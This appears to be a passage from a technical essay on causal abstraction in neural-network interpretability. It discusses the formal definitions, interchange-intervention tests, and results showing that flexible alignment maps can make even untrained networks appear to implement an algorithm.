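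Another difficulty is that Lorenz and Tull require τ to be surjective, but an encoder maps fewer numbers to more. An encoder that measures directions and replaces negative results by 0 is linear on each of finitely many regions of the plane, so its values cover only finitely many flat pieces of three-dimensional space, and it cannot produce every list of three features. If the model keeps only the lists that the encoder can produce, the features no longer vary independently, and a do-intervention on one of them may produce a list outside the model.

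Sparse autoencoders are usually trained to reconstruct activations accurately with few active features. This training does not involve comparing the effects of interventions. A sparse autoencoder may still give a good approximate abstraction of a particular network, but showing this would require a separate test.

### Do strong abstractions need disjoint sets?

If Beckers and Halpern are right that every strong abstraction is constructive, under a few minor technical conditions, then disjoint sets don't have to be assumed separately. Matching every high-level do-intervention with a low-level one would already require giving each high-level variable its own low-level variables.

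Englberger and Dhami offer the rotated concepts and the three concepts in a plane as counterexamples, without checking the technical conditions. The rotated example fails an earlier requirement. The high-level intervention do(a = 0) corresponds to the diagonal line h₁ + h₂ = 0 in the space of activations. A do-intervention on the neurons can only leave a horizontal line, a vertical line, a single point or the whole plane, so the abstraction is not strong in Beckers and Halpern's sense. If we take a and b as the low-level variables instead, the intervention has a counterpart, but the sets are disjoint again. The three concepts in a plane do not form a model of Beckers and Halpern's kind, where every combination of values is a separate state.

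Lorenz and Tull define strong abstractions more broadly, allowing any kind of low-level intervention, and prove that every iso-constructive abstraction is strong in this sense. The abstraction between the multiplication network and its sign model is therefore strong, although it is not constructive.

This does not refute the conjecture, which concerns only do-interventions. Lorenz and Tull remark, without writing out a proof, that restricting their definition to low-level do-interventions makes finding a strong abstraction equivalent to finding disjoint sets. They add that even this equivalence would not settle the conjecture, because the two frameworks differ in other ways. Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ and require it to preserve order, and they allow fewer kinds of causal model.

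Some technical condition is certainly necessary, as an example with a switch shows. Let U be a random bit, let X₁ and X₂ both copy U, and let X₃ be 1. In the high-level model, A and B both copy U. Define τ by

$$(A,B) = \begin{cases}(X_1,X_2) & \text{if } X_3=1\\ (X_2,X_1) & \text{if } X_3=0 .\end{cases}$$

Setting X₃ = 1 and X₁ = 1 matches do(A = 1) and leaves B equal to U. So does setting X₃ = 0 and X₂ = 1. There are 27 low-level do-interventions, including the one that does nothing. Each either has no high-level counterpart under Beckers and Halpern's rule or gives the same outcome as its counterpart, and every high-level do-intervention has at least one match, so the abstraction is strong. But A and B each depend on all three low-level variables, so no choice of disjoint sets of low-level variables fits τ.

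The example also satisfies Lorenz and Tull's definition with do-interventions only, so their remark needs a further condition too, at least if the disjoint sets have to go with the given τ. Many neural networks contain gates that, much like X₃, let one signal or another through, so a condition that rules out such gates may be a significant restriction for networks.

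## What tests on trained neural networks show

Researchers test abstractions of trained networks with interchange interventions. They swap activations between two runs of the network, predict the outcome with a simple algorithm, and count how often the network's output matches the prediction. The score depends heavily on which changes of coordinates the researcher allows.

### The standard test

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply the test to a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does:

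$$y = \big((x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)\big) .$$

The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose an algorithm. Here it computes a bit V for whether the first pair matches and a bit W for whether the second pair does, and answers yes if V = W.
2. Choose a layer of the network and an invertible map ρ from its activations to new coordinates. Assign one block of coordinates to V and another to W.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Replace the V block of the base run with that of the source run, return to the neurons with ρ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
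4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

Suppose both pairs match in the base input, but the first pair does not match in the source input. After the swap, the algorithm has V = 0 and W = 1, so its output changes from yes to no. The network passes if its output is also no. The proportion of swaps it passes is its interchange intervention accuracy, which *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes as one criterion for a faithful abstraction.

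Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to adjust ρ so that the network passes as many training swaps as possible, then scores the result on a separate set of swaps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an early result with this method. In a network that had learned the puzzle, no sets of neurons could serve as V and W, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to find them.

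The test samples the consistency equation for interchange queries after a change of coordinates. Let L be the part of the network up to the chosen layer, R the rest of the network, and H the algorithm. For a base input b and a source input s, the equation is

$$\tau_Y\Big(R\big(\rho^{-1}(\mathrm{swap}(\rho(L(b)),\,\rho(L(s))))\big)\Big) = H_Y\big(b\,;\,V=H_V(s)\big) ,$$

where τ_Y picks the network's most probable answer. Like any interchange test, it leaves out block values that no source input produces. It also never constructs τ_V, the function that should turn the V block into a value of V, because it looks only at the final answer.

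The score is also an average. On any single swap the two answers either agree or differ, so the total variation error is 0 or 1. A score of 95% therefore means an average error of 0.05 and a worst-case error of 1. Even if the network passes all of 10,000 random swaps, we can only be 95% confident that it fails fewer than 0.03% of such swaps. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replaces the single score with groups of inputs on which the abstraction is nearly perfect. Someone must still propose the algorithm, and the paper's experiments mostly involve algorithms with one inner variable.

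### High scores from untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with non-linear maps, implemented as small invertible neural networks. Their second task uses prompts such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", which the model should complete with "Anna". The algorithm has one inner bit, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The language models come from Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints.

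| Network | Task | Swaps used to fit ρ | Best score with a non-linear ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 16 neurons, trained | matching pairs | 1,280,000 | near-perfect in every layer |
| The same network, untrained | matching pairs | 1,280,000 | over 80% |
| Pythia with 410 million parameters, trained | names | 1,000,000, used twice | near-perfect |
| Pythia with 31 to 410 million parameters, untrained | names | 1,000,000, used twice | 100% |

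The score for matching pairs was computed from 10,000 further swaps. With rotations, the trained network's score fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that V and W are easy to find early in the network and hard to find later. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the names task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave near-perfect scores at every checkpoint, even those before that step. The models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task. They could still be aligned with the algorithm, though less accurately after full training than before it.

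An untrained model can pass because its activations still contain the input in scrambled form, and ρ can learn to unscramble it. The wrong answers the model gives without a swap do not lower its score, since every run in the test includes one. Reports should therefore always give the network's accuracy without swaps next to its score, as Sutter and colleagues do.

### Why almost any algorithm fits

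They also prove that, if ρ can be any invertible map within each layer, every algorithm for a task passes every possible interchange test on every network that meets these assumptions:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer;
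- the network has enough layers and neurons for the algorithm's variables, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
- the network solves the task.

The second assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in principle, because some language models may be unable to produce certain words, but this seems rare.

A small example shows how the proof works. A network copies two input bits, x₁ and x₂, into two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ > 1.5, so it computes "x₁ and x₂". The proposed algorithm first computes a bit V that is 1 if the inputs differ, then outputs 1 if x₁ = 1 and V = 0. The algorithm matches the network on all four inputs, although no neuron compares the two bits.

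We number the activation patterns (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. We let ρ send pattern k to the pair (k, k) and assign the first coordinate to V, so each coordinate identifies the whole input. Swapping V's coordinate from source pattern j into base pattern k gives (j, k). If j and k differ, no input produces this pair, so we can choose where ρ⁻¹ sends it.

For example, the base (1, 0) and the source (1, 1) give the pair (4, 2). The algorithm gets x₁ = 1 from the base and V = 0 from the source, so it outputs 1. We let ρ⁻¹(4, 2) be the unused activations (3, 0), for which the network also outputs 1. Of the twelve mixed pairs, three must give the output 1 and nine must give the output 0, and there are enough unused activations for both outputs. The network then passes all sixteen swaps because we built the algorithm's answers into ρ⁻¹.

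The general proof does this layer by layer. Only countably many mixed states need to be placed, and uncountably many activations lead to any given answer, so there are always enough activations.

No linear ρ can do this in the example. Suppose V has one coordinate and the base is (1, 0), so that h₁ + h₂ = 1. With a linear ρ, the swap changes this sum by an amount that depends linearly on the difference between source and base. The sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have V = 0, so each must raise the sum by more than 0.5. The source (0, 1) has V = 1 and must not. But

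$$(0,1)-(1,0) = \big[(0,0)-(1,0)\big]+\big[(1,1)-(1,0)\big] ,$$

so it raises the sum by more than 1. Giving both coordinates to V does not help, because the swap then copies the entire source pattern, and (0, 0) produces 0 instead of 1.

The theorem establishes that a suitable ρ exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm that solves the matching puzzle with an inner variable that is a copy of x₁. No type of map scored much above 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The non-linear map exceeded 99% on its training data when trained on 1,000 swaps but did not exceed 55% when trained on 1,280,000, so it probably lacked the capacity to memorise the larger set.

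### Checking the categorical conditions

The categorical definitions place several conditions on τ, ρ and the graphs. We check below whether any of these conditions rules out such maps. Our answer is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

Suppose the two neurons in the example can only be 0 or 1. Let ρ replace (h₁, h₂) by (p, q), where p is 1 if h₁ and h₂ differ, and q = h₁. In these coordinates, the network outputs 1 if q = 1 and p = 0. With p assigned to V, this is exactly the proposed algorithm.

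| Condition | Does this ρ meet it? |
|---|---|
| τ is surjective | yes, because p takes both values of V |
| ρ is invertible | yes, because p and q determine h₂ |
| the new arrows form no cycle | yes, because ρ stays within one layer |
| every do-intervention matches, not only swaps | yes, for all settings of p |
| the alignment is simple, extra-simple and full | yes |

For the last row, the new graph has the arrows x₁ → p, x₂ → p, x₁ → q, p → y and q → y. The mechanism for V needs only p, and the mechanism for the output needs only q and y, so they share nothing and the abstraction is mechanism-level in all three syntaxes. Its swaps also produce only activations that occur on ordinary inputs, so a rule against unusual activations would not exclude it.

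The map in the published proof also satisfies the first three conditions, provided that every value of each inner variable occurs for some input. It usually violates simplicity, because the spare coordinates carry the whole input past the algorithm's variables. One can avoid this violation by adding arrows to the algorithm, from every input to every later variable, that the mechanisms do not use.

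*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that composing an exact transformation with any invertible change of variables gives another exact transformation, so exactness does not determine where the network represents a high-level variable. Excluding the map from (h₁, h₂) to (p, q) requires restricting ρ, for example to linear maps.

### Limits on ρ and tests on new names

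Geiger, Harding and Icard build such a restriction into their definition, under which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of admissible maps. They hold that the choice of class should depend on the purpose of the explanation, and argue that these questions are best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

The results on the names task give some support to allowing only rotations. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the score with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy.

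But rotations may miss variables that a network uses. Small recurrent networks can store the items of a sequence at different magnitudes, which no linear map can separate. In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables with linear representations need several dimensions. Sutter and colleagues are less confident that representations are linear, and cite evidence that language models place numbers on a helix.

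Another safeguard is to test ρ on inputs unlike those used to fit it. In the main names experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, they could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a flexible map. The trained model still reached a perfect score with a non-linear map and a fairly high score with a rotation.

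This is the most encouraging result in the paper because it separates a trained model from an untrained one without assuming linearity. It suggests that the maps for untrained models had partly memorised the names. But the experiment covers only one task, and a ρ can generalise to new inputs without reflecting how the network works. For example, the map from (h₁, h₂) to (p, q) is a simple formula that requires no memorisation.

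### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect what the model writes. They show that an alignment can still make gender appear to control whether the next verb is singular or plural.

To see how, let n be a coordinate that makes the verb plural when it is positive, and let g be the extra neuron, with g = −1 for "man" and g = 1 for "woman". Both subjects are singular, so n = −1. Let

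$$\rho(n,g) = (n+g,\;g)$$

and swap the first coordinate. With "man" as the base and "woman" as the source, the new coordinates are (0, −1). Going back gives n = 0 − (−1) = 1, and the verb becomes plural. The swap has carried information about gender into n, which the network itself never does.

On some swaps, this toy alignment does not match a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Swapping between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the verb stays singular when the rule requires a plural. This problem does not arise in tasks the network already solves, because the original answer is correct whenever base and source have the same value.

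Addition is such a task. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a model has a variable for the carry, replacing its value with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, gets 99.1% of two-digit sums right, but earlier work had failed to find the carry with rotations. Sutter and colleagues allowed slightly more general maps, which rotate a layer and then apply an invertible linear map to just two coordinates. On held-out test data, these maps controlled the carry much better than rotations did.

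That could mean that rotations are too restrictive and the researchers had found the real carry, so they moved the activations around the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, but moving along the other diagonal shifted the answer up or down by 10. If the model really uses a feature, the direction that separates its values should be closely related to the direction that changes the answer. The researchers did find this relationship when they repeated the analysis for subject-verb agreement.

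Removing the plane from the activations lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. The plane may therefore matter slightly, and other parts of the model may compensate for its loss, as the paper acknowledges. Still, the model can add almost perfectly without the plane, so it seems unlikely to rely on it for carrying.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. Under stricter assumptions, a rotation suffices. They argue that connecting two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful to the network even if every swap succeeds. In an earlier dispute about a related case, Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 that a swap can use directions that the network normally ignores. Wu and colleagues replied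 that a genuine representation may also lie partly along such directions, so using them does not by itself show that an alignment is false. For the carry, the map of the plane and the removal test provide separate evidence that a swap score cannot.

### Circuits as intermediate models

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* places circuits in its category of causal models and abstractions, where a map F → A means that A is an abstraction of F. The models with a map to A form the slice category over A, and those with a map from F form the coslice category under F.

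Let F be the network and A the two-variable model of the task. A circuit F′ is an intermediate model with maps

$$F\to F'\to A$$

whose composite is the original abstraction from F to A. In other words, we can simplify the network to the circuit first and then simplify the circuit to the task.

This definition needs a further condition to pick out interesting circuits, because F′ = F and F′ = A both satisfy it. Englberger and Dhami identify the models under F with its subnetworks, but these models also include ones that merge neurons or values.

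In Englberger and Dhami's framework, deleting a neuron moves its computation into the neuron it feeds. Circuit experiments, by contrast, often switch off the neurons outside the proposed circuit and check whether the network can still do the task. Suppose y = h₁ + h₂ and we delete h₂. The new mechanism for y computes h₂ from the inputs and adds it to h₁, so h₂'s contribution to y remains. Under the framework's graph rules, a neuron that feeds two or more others cannot be deleted, and most neurons in a trained network do feed two or more. The framework describes how a circuit relates to a network and a task, but it does not yet provide a way to find circuits.

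### The mechanism-level conditions in practice

The experiments described here all compare outputs after swaps. None directly tests a categorical definition or checks the graph conditions for a mechanism-level abstraction, so they do not show how often those conditions hold, a question Lorenz and Tull left open.

Even without an experiment, we can predict that ordinary trained networks would probably fail the exact conditions. Each neuron in the first layer of the matching-pairs network receives all 16 input numbers. Training rarely makes weights cancel exactly, so after a rotation the V block will almost certainly still depend a little on x₃ and x₄. The new graph then has arrows from x₃ and x₄ to the V block, while in the algorithm V depends only on x₁ and x₂. The alignment is therefore not simple, however weak the extra influence is.

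An approximate test would be more useful. One could fit a function τ_V that predicts from the V block whether the first pair matches, then change x₃ and x₄ while keeping x₁ and x₂ fixed. If the prediction stays correct on new inputs, the mechanism equation for V holds approximately. A second experiment could set the V and W blocks independently and check whether they determine the answer. Together, the two experiments would show which mechanism is at fault when an alignment fails, which a single score cannot do. The experiments would still need a restriction on ρ, since the map from (h₁, h₂) to (p, q) satisfies every mechanism equation exactly.
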